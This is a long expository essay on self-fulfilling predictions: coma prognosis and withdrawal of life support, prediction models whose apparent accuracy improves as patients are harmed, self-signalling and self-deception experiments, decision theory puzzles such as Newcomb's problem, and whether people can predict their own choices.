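Doctors can observe those outcomes if they keep treating patients who have bad signs. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after their cardiac arrest. They left out 39 patients from whom doctors withdrew support in the first four weeks and lost track of nine others, which left 101. A year later, 33 of these had at most a moderate disability, 25 had more serious disabilities, and 43 had died.

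In the first week, single signs often wrongly predicted a poor outcome. Of 29 patients who had their reflexes tested that week and later did well, 5 had absent brainstem reflexes, a false positive rate of 17%. Of 19 who had an EEG that week and later did well, 2 had a very bad result. By the end of the second week, the most recent reflex test wrongly predicted a poor outcome for only 1 of 33 patients, and the most recent EEG for none of 20.

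According to Goetze and colleagues, doctors make most decisions to withdraw life support between 3 and 10 days after a cardiac arrest, although some patients take two weeks or longer to wake. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports a rule from a current international trial that doctors should not withdraw life support for neurological reasons alone in the first 72 hours. That rule prevents the earliest mistakes, but the German patients with misleading signs had already been in a coma for at least 72 hours.

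Combinations of signs were much more accurate. Under European guidelines, doctors should see at least two bad signs before they predict a poor outcome. In the first week, 15 of the German patients had two or more, and one of them later did well. That patient had absent reflexes and a very bad EEG, but no bad signs remained by the second week. Within 14 days, 16 patients had two or more bad signs, and none of them did well.

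Sixteen patients are too few to settle the question. If each had a 17% chance of recovery, a group of 16 would have no recoveries about one time in twenty. To rule out a chance of 1% or more with the same confidence, researchers would need to see no recoveries among about 300 such patients. Goetze and colleagues point to two larger cohorts, from South Korea and Italy, where doctors seldom or never withdrew support. Neither had any false positives for any pair of recommended signs, which makes it less likely that the German result was luck.

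Goetze and colleagues also examined the 39 patients they had left out. If doctors had been giving up on people who could recover, some of the 39 should have resembled the patients who did well. They did not:

| | Support withdrawn early | Treated, did badly | Treated, did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median enzyme level (µg/l) | 81.6 | 29.6 | 20.3 |
| No brain response to nerve stimulation | 48% | 7% | 0% |
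| Median of best scores on a 23-point recovery scale | 1 | 4 | 17 |

This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison is partly circular. If doctors withdraw support because of bad signs, the patients they withdraw it from will have bad signs whether or not those signs are reliable. Half of the excluded patients with a known date of death had died by day 11, so they also had less time to improve their scores. Only three of the patients whose treatment continued lacked a brain response to nerve stimulation, so the study provides little evidence about that sign, which nearly half of the excluded patients had.

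The doctors also knew the test results and may have treated patients with bad signs less intensively after the first four weeks. Goetze and colleagues did not systematically record causes of death or later limits on treatment. The predictions could therefore still have contributed to some of the 43 deaths.

Where the law restricts withdrawal of life support, fewer patients are missing from the data. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 130 patients at a hospital in Daejeon, South Korea, in *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*. Since 2018, Korean law has allowed withdrawal only under tight restrictions, and at least two doctors must declare that the patient cannot recover. At this hospital, doctors withdrew support only from patients with brain death whose families had refused organ donation.

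Six months later, 62 of the 130 patients had done well. Six of those 62, or 9.7%, had shown no brainstem reflexes three to four days after their cardiac arrest. In a hospital that withdrew life support on that sign alone, all six would have died, and their deaths would have been counted as correct predictions. A brain scan wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 1 of 58 patients who did well, and a very bad EEG did so for none of 28.

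Combining the signs again removed all the false positives. This result is weaker evidence than the German one because Park and colleagues combined the signs into a statistical score, and setting a score's cutoff high enough can usually eliminate false positives in a given set of patients. A reserve group of 36 patients had no false positives either, but few of them had recovered.

The studies also define a good outcome differently. Park and colleagues count a patient who is conscious but dependent on others as a poor outcome. Elmer and colleagues count a patient who leaves hospital in that state as a good outcome, because most patients improve over the following months. The same prediction of a poor outcome can therefore count as correct in Park's Daejeon study but as a false positive in Elmer's study of an American registry.

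Together, the cohorts support the guidelines' requirement for more than one sign and suggest repeating the tests in the second week. But fewer than a quarter of the German patients who did badly had two or more bad signs within 14 days, so a doctor who waits for that combination will remain uncertain about most of them.

### When worse care makes a model look better

A model's record can improve because doctors acted on it and harmed patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves this for discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who have an outcome from those who do not. Medical researchers use this measure most often. The usual score is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.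 Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

In one example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because their predicted survival is shorter. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping and still gives it to those it does not help.

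Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's discrimination is 0.60. When the new policy withholds it from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more of them die and discrimination rises to 0.71. The model already predicted worse survival for these patients, so the extra deaths widen the gap between the two groups.

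The coma example works the same way. If doctors treat all 1,000 patients, the test's discrimination is 0.69. If they withdraw support from the 300 with bad results, it rises to 0.74, only because 30 people who would have recovered die.

The theorem assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, that they now treat only one of two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under those conditions, if the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with good forecasts, discrimination cannot fall, and it rises whenever the change of policy affects anyone's outcome. This is true whether the policy helps patients, by treating some when nobody was treated before, or harms them, by withdrawing treatment from some when everyone had it. The result holds regardless of how accurate the model was on past data.

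Many models have the opposite purpose, which is to find high-risk patients so that doctors can treat them. A useful model of this kind can look worse after doctors start using it. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves its risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's discrimination falls from 0.66 to 0.56, and a hospital that judged the model by that score might stop using it.

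| Who gets the treatment now | Before the model | If discrimination rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to survive | Doctors treated everyone | The model did harm | The model helped |
| Patients likely to survive | Doctors treated nobody | The model helped | The model did harm |
| Patients at high risk | Doctors treated everyone | The model helped | The model did harm |
| Patients at high risk | Doctors treated nobody | The model did harm | The model helped |

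Van Amsterdam and colleagues intend this table for checking afterwards whether a model did harm, not for approving new ones. Hospitals rarely meet its conditions exactly, since doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a model is introduced. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, the researchers found harmful models whose discrimination rose by more than 0.1. They do not report a hospital where this has happened, but they note that doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid giving patients with poor forecasts a treatment expected to be futile. The example in their paper uses the same kind of policy.

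A calibration check would expose the problem in the radiotherapy case, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and now only 20% do. But a hospital could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was too optimistic and retrain it, which would lower the forecast for these patients to 20%. The model would then be calibrated again, and the case for denying them radiotherapy would look stronger.

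A second theorem concerns a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, without any retraining. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that such a model has not changed the outcome it predicts. The reason is that, for each group of patients,

change in survival rate = change in the share treated × effect of treatment on survival

Treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points among patients with fast-growing tumours, so when doctors go from treating all of them to treating none, survival falls by 20 points. If the old forecast still fits a group, its survival has not changed, so either doctors treat the group as they did before or the treatment makes no difference to its survival.

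The paper's conclusion that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions goes a little too far. If the medical centre had instead stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have remained calibrated. Yet 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. The theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. It also depends on there being just two groups with different forecasts. If several kinds of patient share a forecast, the average can stay the same while some patients gain and others lose.

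Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that hospitals judge models by what happens to patients, ideally by giving a random subset of doctors access to the predictions. They also prefer models that forecast outcomes both with and without treatment. Such a model would have shown at once who benefited from the radiotherapy. But it needs data on both options, and the records may contain hardly any coma patients who had the worst signs and whose treatment continued.

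### What is wrong with a prediction that comes true

King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions are a problem, apart from any harm they do, because they create "errors without error signals". They imagine police software that develops a fault and starts to name crime hotspots at random. One captain sends extra patrols to the named places. Her officers record more crime there because more of them are looking, and she concludes that the software works. Another captain uses the same forecasts only to share out the difficult shifts, without changing the number of patrols. She sees no more crime in the named places than elsewhere, so she finds out that something is wrong.

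Doctors who withdraw life support know that the patient will die as a result, and they do it to spare him something worse. So they need not make the mistake of the first captain, who thought that her patrols had no effect on the crime figures. King and Mertens warn that a different error can follow. A doctor who has withdrawn support from fifty patients after the same bad result, and has seen all fifty die, may come to trust the test more, even though the deaths don't show whether any of the patients could have recovered.

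This argument does not show that the doctor was wrong to withdraw support. Mertens and colleagues accept that doctors must act on the best evidence available and will sometimes be mistaken. In their view, doctors fail morally when they do not admit that their decision settled an outcome that was still uncertain.

Checking the test would mean continuing treatment despite a credible prediction that it will do no good. In the example, treating all 300 patients with bad results would save 30, while the other 270 would die later or survive with severe brain damage. Those 270 would suffer largely so that doctors could give future patients better forecasts. Mertens and colleagues therefore think that a doctor's duty to the patient often requires withdrawing treatment, even though this destroys the evidence needed to check the test. Cohorts from countries that restrict withdrawal are valuable partly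 because nobody there has to continue treatment for the sake of research.

Withdrawing treatment may also have been the right decision even if the patient could have recovered. Elmer and colleagues point out that families can rightly choose to stop when the patient would not have accepted the likely quality of life, or weeks of intensive care for a small chance of waking. Goetze and colleagues report that in their hospitals, patients' wishes, other illnesses and condition before the arrest influenced such decisions more than the test results did.

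This is a good defence of many individual decisions, but it depends on families getting an accurate forecast. Someone might want treatment to continue for a 10% chance of recovery but not for a 1% chance. In the example, 30 of the 300 patients with bad results, or 10%, would recover. A doctor who relied on the hospital's own records would tell all 300 families that no such patient had ever recovered. Some families would agree to withdraw support from a person who would have wanted to go on, and each of those deaths would make the record look stronger to the next family.

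## Actions chosen for what they would show

A patient who hears that a good appetite is a sign of recovery may force down his dinner. This brings him no closer to recovering, and how much he eats is no longer a guide to his health. An act is diagnostic if it is evidence of a good or bad fact but doesn't cause it. Its value as evidence depends on why the person did it. Doctors who act on a prognosis can hide its errors, but here the person being tested spoils the evidence himself, often without noticing.

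### Cold water and a healthy heart

Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984) tested whether people choose actions that would indicate a good fact but cannot cause it. Thirty-eight undergraduates believed they had joined a study of the medical side of athletics. Each held a forearm in circulating cold water until the pain became too much, which took 30 or 40 seconds according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology*. Before a second try, they pedalled an exercise bicycle and were told that people have one of two types of heart, one that causes illness and an early death and one that brings a long and healthy life. The experimenters told some students that exercise increases cold tolerance in people with the healthy type, and told the rest that exercise decreases it.

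Most students' times changed in the direction they had heard was healthy. This result is convincing because the two groups heard opposite stories. Exercise or a numb arm might have lengthened or shortened everyone's times, but could hardly have lengthened one group's times and shortened the other's.

The philosopher Alfred Mele recounts in *Real Self-Deception* (1998) that most of the students denied having tried to change their times. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) reports that a significant minority admitted it, and that those who did were pessimistic about the health of their hearts.

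Invented figures show why pessimism made sense. Suppose half of all people have a healthy heart, and 80% of the healthy and 20% of the unhealthy naturally tolerate the cold for a long time after exercise. Among 1,000 people, 400 healthy and 100 unhealthy people then last a long time. Someone who lasts a long time therefore has an 80% chance of being healthy, compared with 20% for someone who lasts a short time.

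Now suppose that half of the 500 people who would naturally stop early force themselves to hold on. They are 50 healthy and 200 unhealthy people, so 450 healthy and 300 unhealthy people now have long times, and the chance that someone with a long time is healthy falls to 60%. If all 500 hold on, everyone has a long time and that chance is 50%, the same as before the test.

These figures are right for a doctor who sees only the times, or for a person who cannot tell whether she was trying to stay in longer. But someone who knows that she wanted to stop at 35 seconds and stayed in for the sake of the result is a natural early stopper. Only 20% of that group are healthy, so her chance of being healthy is still 20% despite her long time.

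### Effort that people do not notice

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying to change their times believed both that they had not tried and, unconsciously, that they had. Mele accepts that these students tried and that most of them denied it sincerely, but he sees no need for the unconscious belief. In his view, a student's desire for a healthy heart and her belief that a longer time would be a sign of one are enough to keep her arm in the water, whether or not any part of her believes she is doing it on purpose. He compares her to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, while believing that she only wants to be a lawyer.

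Mele's account is simpler. On either account, a student who overlooks her own effort will think her chance of being healthy is 80% when she ought to think it is 20%. Quattrone and Tversky suggested that pain made the effort easy to overlook, because most people believe they can't control their heart or their pain threshold.

Direct replications of the cold-water study are hard to find, but later experiments have tested the same idea with other cover stories. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed their pain tolerance in the direction that was supposed to predict good skin in the future, but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite. The paper's explanation is that people know an act may be partly deliberate and partly beyond their control, and give more weight to whichever cause suits them.

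Choosing an action for what it would show is easier when the result is vague. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) describes four experiments in which people tracked dots on a screen. The experimenters told them to go as fast as they could and that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. People adjusted their speed to get the flattering result when the feedback used vague terms, but not when it gave precise values.

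People also overlook help that is in plain view. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, 36 people took a test with the answers available, then looked at a second test, which had no answers, and predicted their scores on it. They overestimated their scores by 0.73 standard deviations. On a third test the gap was 0.35, and on a fourth it was too small to distinguish from zero. People who never had the answers showed no such gap. The first score was poor evidence of ability, but the people who had inflated it stopped relying on it only after two disappointing results.

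### Self-signalling

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec built a formal model of such behaviour in the 1990s, which they called self-signalling. The person in the model has some characteristic that matters to her but that she cannot observe directly. She learns about it from what she does. As Mijović-Prelec and Prelec present the model, she chooses the act x with the highest total value:

V(x) = u(x, θ₀) + λ × Σ v(θ) P(θ | x)

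Here θ is a possible value of the hidden characteristic and θ₀ is the true value. The first term, u, is the pleasure or pain of the act itself. In the second term, v(θ) is how good or bad it would feel to discover that the characteristic is θ, P(θ | x) is how likely she thinks θ is after seeing herself do x, and λ is how much she cares about such news.

In the cold-water example, θ is her natural tolerance, which she values as a sign of health. Suppose each percentage point in her estimated chance of being healthy is worth one point to her, and λ is 1. Whether she holds on depends on how she interprets her own behaviour, which the model allows her to do in two ways.

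She may treat her acts as plain evidence, unaware that her wish for good news affects them. She then concludes that her chance is 80% if she holds on for a long time and 20% if she holds on for a short time. Holding on longer raises her estimate by 60 percentage points, so she will do it if that increase matters more to her than the extra pain.

A person may also discount what her acts show about her because she knows why people like her do them. Suppose that holding on is equally painful for everyone who would naturally stop early. As more of them hold on, lasting a long time reveals less about a person, until holding on is no longer worth the pain or everyone is doing it.

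| Pain of holding on | Early stoppers who hold on | Chance of health after a long time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 points or more | None | 80% |
| 50 points | One in five | 70% |
| 40 points | Half | 60% |
| 30 points or less | All | 50% |

If the pain is as bad as losing 20 points, everyone endures it and each ends up with the 50% she started with. Nobody wants to stop early, though, because a short time would still mean 20%. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student who keeps announcing that she will finish her dissertation within the year. The announcement may not reassure her, but she keeps making it because she would immediately believe the opposite.

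The model works only if the characteristic is hidden. A woman who felt the urge to pull out her arm, and knew what it meant, would put her chance of being healthy at 20% whatever she did next, so she would have no reason to keep her arm in.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model with 85 Princeton students, who stood to lose money by deceiving themselves. The students classified 100 Korean characters, which none of them could read, as more "male-like" or "female-like", and earned two cents whenever they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. They then went through the same characters in a different order, guessing the sex of each one before they saw it and classifying it afterwards. Correct guesses and correct classifications earned two cents each, but the students learned their totals only at the end.

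A student who has guessed "male" and then sees a character that looks female can admit the mistake or decide that the character looks male after all. Deciding that it looks male does not make her guess more accurate and will probably make her classification worse. To vary the temptation, the experimenters offered some students a $40 bonus for being among the three best guessers and others the same bonus for being among the three best classifiers.

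Students with the classification bonus changed their original judgement to agree with their guess on 18.3% of trials and to contradict their guess on 11.7%. The second rate is an estimate of how often people change their minds for no particular reason, so the excess was 6.6 percentage points. Among students with the guessing bonus, the rates were 23.4% and 8.6%, and the excess was more than twice as large, at 14.8 points. A guess might simply influence how people see the next character, which could explain an excess in both groups but not the difference between them, unless the guessing bonus also made people pay more attention to their guesses.

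The students' confidence fits the idea that some people discount their own acts as evidence. Students who favoured their guesses moderately gained the most confidence from doing so, while those who favoured them heavily gained less, presumably because they had begun to notice what they were doing.

### Is a vote good news?

In their second experiment, on voting, Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about what decides an election. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, each student imagined supporting Party A in a country where both parties had four million supporters and another four million people were independent. Under one theory, supporters of both parties would turn out equally and the independents would decide the result. Under the other, the independents would split evenly and the party with the higher turnout would win.

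One vote adds the same amount to Party A's total under either theory. But if turnout among supporters decides the election, a student who finds herself willing to vote has some evidence that millions of people like her are willing too, and that her party will win. More students said they would vote under this theory than under the other.

This is weaker evidence than the cold-water study, because saying that one would vote in an imaginary country takes no effort. The students may also have felt a stronger duty to vote when they heard that their party's turnout mattered. Quattrone and Tversky called the effect the "voter's illusion", which implies that it is a mistake to vote because of what voting would show, but philosophers disagree about whether it is.

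Two theories of rational choice differ on whether a person should choose an act for what it would show. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news, so she judges each act by P(outcome | act). Under causal decision theory, she should consider only what the act would bring about, so she uses P(outcome | do(act)) instead. The theories agree about most decisions, because an act is usually good news only if it has good effects.

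They seem to disagree about the smoking lesion. Imagine that a brain lesion causes cancer and also makes people inclined to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Half of all people have the lesion, and 80% of those with it smoke, as do 20% of those without it. A smoker then has an 80% chance of having the lesion and a non-smoker a 20% chance, just as in the cold-water example. Suppose someone who enjoys smoking gains 10 points from it and loses 100 from having the lesion.

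On the evidential calculation, smoking is worth 10 − 80 = −70 and abstaining is worth −20, so she should abstain. But abstaining can't remove a lesion, and smoking makes her 10 points better off whether or not she has one. Causal theorists conclude that she should smoke. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1981 that evidential theory in general recommends "managing the news", which means arranging to receive good news without making anything better.

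Defenders of evidential theory answered with the "tickle" reply, which Ellery Eells developed in 1982. The lesion presumably influences the choice by producing a desire to smoke. A smoker who notices this desire (the tickle) already has the evidence of a lesion that smoking would give her. Suppose 80% of people with the desire have the lesion. Once she knows she has the desire, her chance of having the lesion is 80% whether she smokes or not. Smoking then has an expected value of −70 and abstaining −80, so evidential theory also recommends smoking.

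This reply works for the person who knows that she wanted to stop at 35 seconds, but not for someone who is unaware of her motives. Most of the students in the cold-water study apparently didn't notice theirs. Eells could answer that he was describing an ideally rational person, who knows what she wants. But people with imperfect self-knowledge also have to make decisions, and the tickle reply gives them no reason to ignore what their acts would reveal about them.

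Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, is harder for both sides. A predictor who is right 90% of the time puts $1,000 in a clear box. He also puts $1 million in a closed box if he predicts that the chooser will take only that box, but leaves it empty if he predicts that she will take both. She chooses after he has left.

On the evidential calculation, taking only the closed box is worth 90% × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 10% × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. On the causal calculation, taking both is better, because the closed box is already full or empty and taking the other box adds $1,000 in either case. People who take only the closed box end up much richer on average. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has rewarded them for being irrational, and that each of them would have had $1,000 more by taking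 both.

Whether the tickle reply applies depends on how the predictor works. If he relies on an inclination that she can feel before she decides, her choice adds nothing to what she knows, and evidential theory also recommends taking both boxes. If he can somehow reproduce her whole train of thought, no earlier feeling tells her as much as the choice itself, and the theories still disagree. (Some philosophers doubt that a person can assign a probability to her own choice while she is making it.)

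### When today's choice changes tomorrow's

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that willpower comes from treating each choice as a test case for later ones. A person who sees herself resist temptation today may be more likely to resist tomorrow because of it. So although resisting for this reason resembles managing the news, it can also help to cause the later self-control that it is a sign of.

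Ainslie began from evidence that people and animals discount delayed rewards very steeply at first and then more gently. A simple version of this is

value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose a person can take 50 now or 100 in a day and a half, and she values each reward at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. The 50 is worth 50 to her and the 100 is worth 100/2.5 = 40, so she takes the smaller reward. Ten days earlier she would have preferred the larger one, since the two were then worth about 4.5 and 8. Her preference reverses as the smaller reward gets close, which is why people make resolutions and break them.

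Now suppose she will face the same choice five times, five days apart, and believes that she will do every time what she does today. The five smaller rewards are worth

50 + 8.3 + 4.5 + 3.1 + 2.4 = 68.4 (the terms shown add to slightly less because of rounding)

and the five larger ones are worth

40 + 13.3 + 8 + 5.7 + 4.4 = 71.5 (again allowing for rounding).

The larger rewards are now worth more in total. This takes at least four choices. The method works only because of the shape of the discount curve. If each day's delay reduced a reward's value by the same percentage, the ratio of the smaller reward's value to the larger's would be the same in every pair, so adding up the pairs would not change which was worth more.

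Waiting today can be worthwhile even if she can't be certain that today's choice will settle the next four. It loses her 10 points, the difference between 50 and 40, while waiting on all four later occasions would gain her 13.1. Waiting today is therefore worth it if it raises her chance of waiting on each later occasion by at least 76 percentage points. Over ten choices, 51 percentage points would be enough. So a person who expects many similar temptations has more reason to take each one seriously.

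Her forecast of her own behaviour is a reflexive prediction. If she expects to give in next week whatever she does today, she gains nothing by holding out now, so she gives in and confirms her expectation. She has a reason to hold out if she expects one success to lead to others. As with the bank run, more than one forecast can come true. In the cold-water study, by contrast, optimism could not change the condition of anyone's heart.

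Ainslie said little about why one lapse should make another more likely. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed an explanation in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). In their model, people do not know how strong their own will is and cannot fully remember the reasons for their past actions. They therefore judge their willpower by their record, and a lapse lowers their opinion of it.

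Suppose a dieter thinks her will is equally likely to be strong or weak. One day in five is a special occasion, such as a wedding, when everyone eats dessert. On ordinary days, strong-willed people never eat it and weak-willed people eat it three times in four. Overall, strong-willed people eat dessert on 20% of days and weak-willed people on 80%. If she later remembers eating dessert at a wedding, she still puts the chance that her will is strong at 50%. If she remembers the dessert but not the occasion, the chance falls to 20%.

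So she may refuse dessert even at the wedding, for fear of how eating it will look to her afterwards. Bénabou and Tirole use this mechanism to explain rules that become too rigid, such as those of misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. In their model, such compulsions are more likely when people have little confidence in their will and can't easily check whether an excuse was genuine. They also find that a period of outside control can make people less willing to test their will later. A child whose parents lock up the biscuits, for example, doesn't learn whether she could have resisted them.

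There is fairly good evidence that people follow personal rules. Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey in which 37% of respondents had set themselves a detailed spending budget, and 45% of those said their spending would otherwise rise a great deal. They also cite an experiment in which about a quarter of people chose a luxury, such as a massage, over cash of equal or greater value. Many said they would have felt obliged to spend the cash on something sensible.

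These findings do not show that people keep the rules out of concern for self-reputation. A household budget might work just because it makes overspending easier to notice. Bénabou and Tirole knew of no study that had tested their mechanism directly. The closest was a 2001 experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, which supported the related idea that people resist temptation because they fear that giving in now means giving in again later.

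People who often lapse both today and tomorrow may simply have weak wills, in which case the first lapse predicts the second without causing it. To test whether the first lapse causes the second, an experimenter would have to change what people expect of themselves while leaving everything else alone. Ainslie admitted that the recursive process he described is hard to study in controlled experiments. An experimenter can set the rewards and the delays, but each choice a person makes changes her forecast of the next one, and asking her for that forecast may change what she does.

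## Predicting one's own decisions

A woman is deciding between red and white wine with dinner. A friend who has seen her order red nine times out of ten can say that she will probably order it again. She has the same evidence, but her choice will make the forecast true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether she can sensibly put a probability on her choice while she is making it.

### Betting on one's own choice

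Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a person who is choosing among several options should not assign a probability to any of them. Isaac Levi defended much the same view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). On this view, the person may still predict other people's choices, and choices of her own that she is not yet considering.

Both philosophers start from the common practice of measuring credence, or degree of belief, by bets. Someone who is 70% sure of rain should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Spohn pointed out that this method fails for a person's own acts. Suppose red wine is worth $10 to the woman and white wine $8. A ticket that pays $1 if she orders white costs 60 cents. White wine with the ticket would be worth only $8.40, so she refuses the ticket and orders red. Another ticket costs $7 and pays $10 if she orders white. The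 odds are worse, but white wine with this ticket is worth $11, so she buys it and orders white. Her choices depend on how much she can gain and not on the odds, so they don't reveal her credence that she will order white.

Levi considers a $1 ticket on the option she already prefers, and argues as follows:

1. Her credence that she will order red equals the highest price she would pay for the ticket.
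2. She can make the ticket pay by ordering red, so she would pay any price up to $1.
3. She is therefore certain that she will order red.
4. But someone who is choosing must regard each of her options as something she might do.
5. White was therefore never an option, and the same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice.

A theory of rational choice would then have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this conclusion by denying that she should have such credences. He accepts that she could have them and does not call them incoherent, but says they would be useless for deciding what to do.

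Wlodek Rabinowicz objected in 2002 that she might be willing to buy the ticket and order red, but not to buy the ticket considered on its own. If she had any doubt that she would order red, she would be wary of paying almost $1 for it. Levi answered that ordering red with the ticket is one of her options, so she has nothing to doubt, and that if she can only wait to see what she orders, she isn't deliberating.

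Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the first step. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, because he expects that worry would keep him awake. A bet on one's own act also interferes with the act. This is a good reply to both betting arguments. The $10 ticket made the woman switch to white wine, so her willingness to buy it doesn't show how likely she was to order white before anyone offered it.

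Hájek also argues that the third step's conclusion does not follow. Even if she is sure she will choose the better wine, she may need time to work out which is better, and until then she can be unsure which she will order. If the wines are equally good and she decides to toss a coin, she ought to give each a probability of 50%. Banning such credences would also rule out some credences about other things. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he could not say how likely he was to go there, he could not say how likely she was to worry.

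Some defenders of the ban say that people have no evidence about a choice they are still making. Hájek replies that they can use their past choices as evidence, as any observer could. He also cites the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that a person's own will gives her evidence that nobody else has and that overrides the rest. A friend predicting which wine she will order has to rely on what she usually orders, while she can notice that she is leaning towards white tonight.

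Spohn's other argument is harder to answer: even if someone choosing between two wines has probabilities for her own choices, they don't help her decide. Stephen White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, illustrates this with someone who is wondering whether to get out of bed and thinks she will probably stay there. If she took that as a reason to get up, and did so, the prediction would be false and her reason would be gone. If she took it as a reason to stay, she would be deferring to a prediction that she could overturn by getting up. Hájek replies that some theories do use such probabilities. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, a person starts with a probability for each option, raises the probabilities of those that look better than her present mixture, and repeats this until the probabilities settle. But those probabilities only show how far her deliberation has got,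 and don't give her a reason to prefer either wine.

The dispute matters for Newcomb's problem, which evidential and causal decision theory answer differently. Levi argues that the usual statement of their disagreement requires the chooser to assign a probability to her own choice. If she can't, he says, Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem.

Pamela Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that a person can even be certain of a choice she has yet to make, which conflicts with Levi's fourth step. A woman may trust a close friend who is sure that she will adopt a child, and so become sure of it herself before she has weighed the reasons and made up her mind. As she comes to see the reasons for adopting, her trust in the friend's forecast can only grow. By contrast, someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness that nothing he does can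 alter. His future is uncertain, but he has no decision to make about it. Hieronymi holds that deliberation makes sense when the outcome depends on the decision, even if the person already knows what she will decide.

### Beliefs that an agent is free to choose

David Velleman argued in 1989 that a person about to act has a freedom in what she believes that observers lack. Suppose a woman leaving work will walk home if she believes she will walk, and will take the tram if she believes she will take it. She has taken the tram on four evenings out of five. A colleague predicting her journey should go by that record, but the woman need not, because whichever belief she holds will be true. She is like the forecaster whose announcement decides whether there is a run on a bank. Velleman thought this freedom helps explain why people feel that their future is open, and that they could feel this way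 even if their acts were already determined.

The argument holds only if believing that one will do something can cause one to do it. Velleman thought it can, because people want to understand what they are doing and so tend to do what they expect to do. He took an intention to be an expectation that leads to action in this way.

Hieronymi separates predictions from decisions more sharply. In one of her examples, a man pays neuroscientists to make him decide to go for a walk at 7.30 every morning. One cold day, before 7.30, he decides to stay on the couch, though he is still sure that the scientists will change his mind. His belief that he will walk doesn't get him up, and he still has to decide to go. Velleman could answer that the man expects to walk because of the scientists, not because his expectation will move him. That seems a fair answer, but it also shows how limited the freedom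 is. A man who has broken many resolutions to stop smoking isn't entitled to believe he will keep the next one merely because he wants that belief to make him stop.

### Should Professor Procrastinate accept?

In 1986 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a professor who is the best person to review a certain book. It would be best for him to accept the invitation and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, though only his own choices would stop him. If he declines, the editor will find someone less qualified who will deliver. Suppose his review is worth 10, the substitute's 6, and no review 0.

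White points out that Spohn's and Levi's arguments do not apply here, because the professor is deciding how to answer the editor and predicting a different choice that he will face later.

Actualists say he ought to decline, because what matters is what would actually happen if he accepted, and the editor would then get no review. Anyone who knew this and cared about the journal would advise him to say no. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Otherwise, they argue, being disposed to neglect a duty would be enough to cancel it. White quotes David Enoch's remark that "I'm not gonna" is barely intelligible as a reply to someone who tells you to save a drowning child.

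Each view has awkward consequences. Jackson and Pargetter hold that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but also that he ought not to accept, although he can't do the first without accepting. Actualism also implies that a kidnapper ought to kill one hostage if he would otherwise freely choose to kill two, even though he could release them both. Possibilism implies that if Procrastinate were a surgeon, he ought to take on a patient who would then die waiting for him, when a colleague could have operated.

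The two views are easier to reconcile if they are treated as answers to different questions. Possibilism concerns what he should do over the coming months, and he can be blamed if he doesn't do it. Actualism is a better guide to the email he has to send tonight. In practice he will not be certain that he would fail, so on the approach Jackson defended in 2014, he should compare expected values. If p is the chance that he writes the review after accepting, accepting is worth 10p and declining is worth 6, so he should accept if p is above 60%. He may also be able to raise p. Hieronymi suggests a side bet that would cost him money if he failed.

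If he declines, he also never finds out whether he would have written this review, just as doctors who withdraw a patient's treatment never find out whether it would have worked. At fifty, a professor who wrote nothing in his thirties and has declined every invitation since will have no new evidence about himself, however much he has changed.

### Taking responsibility for a predicted failure

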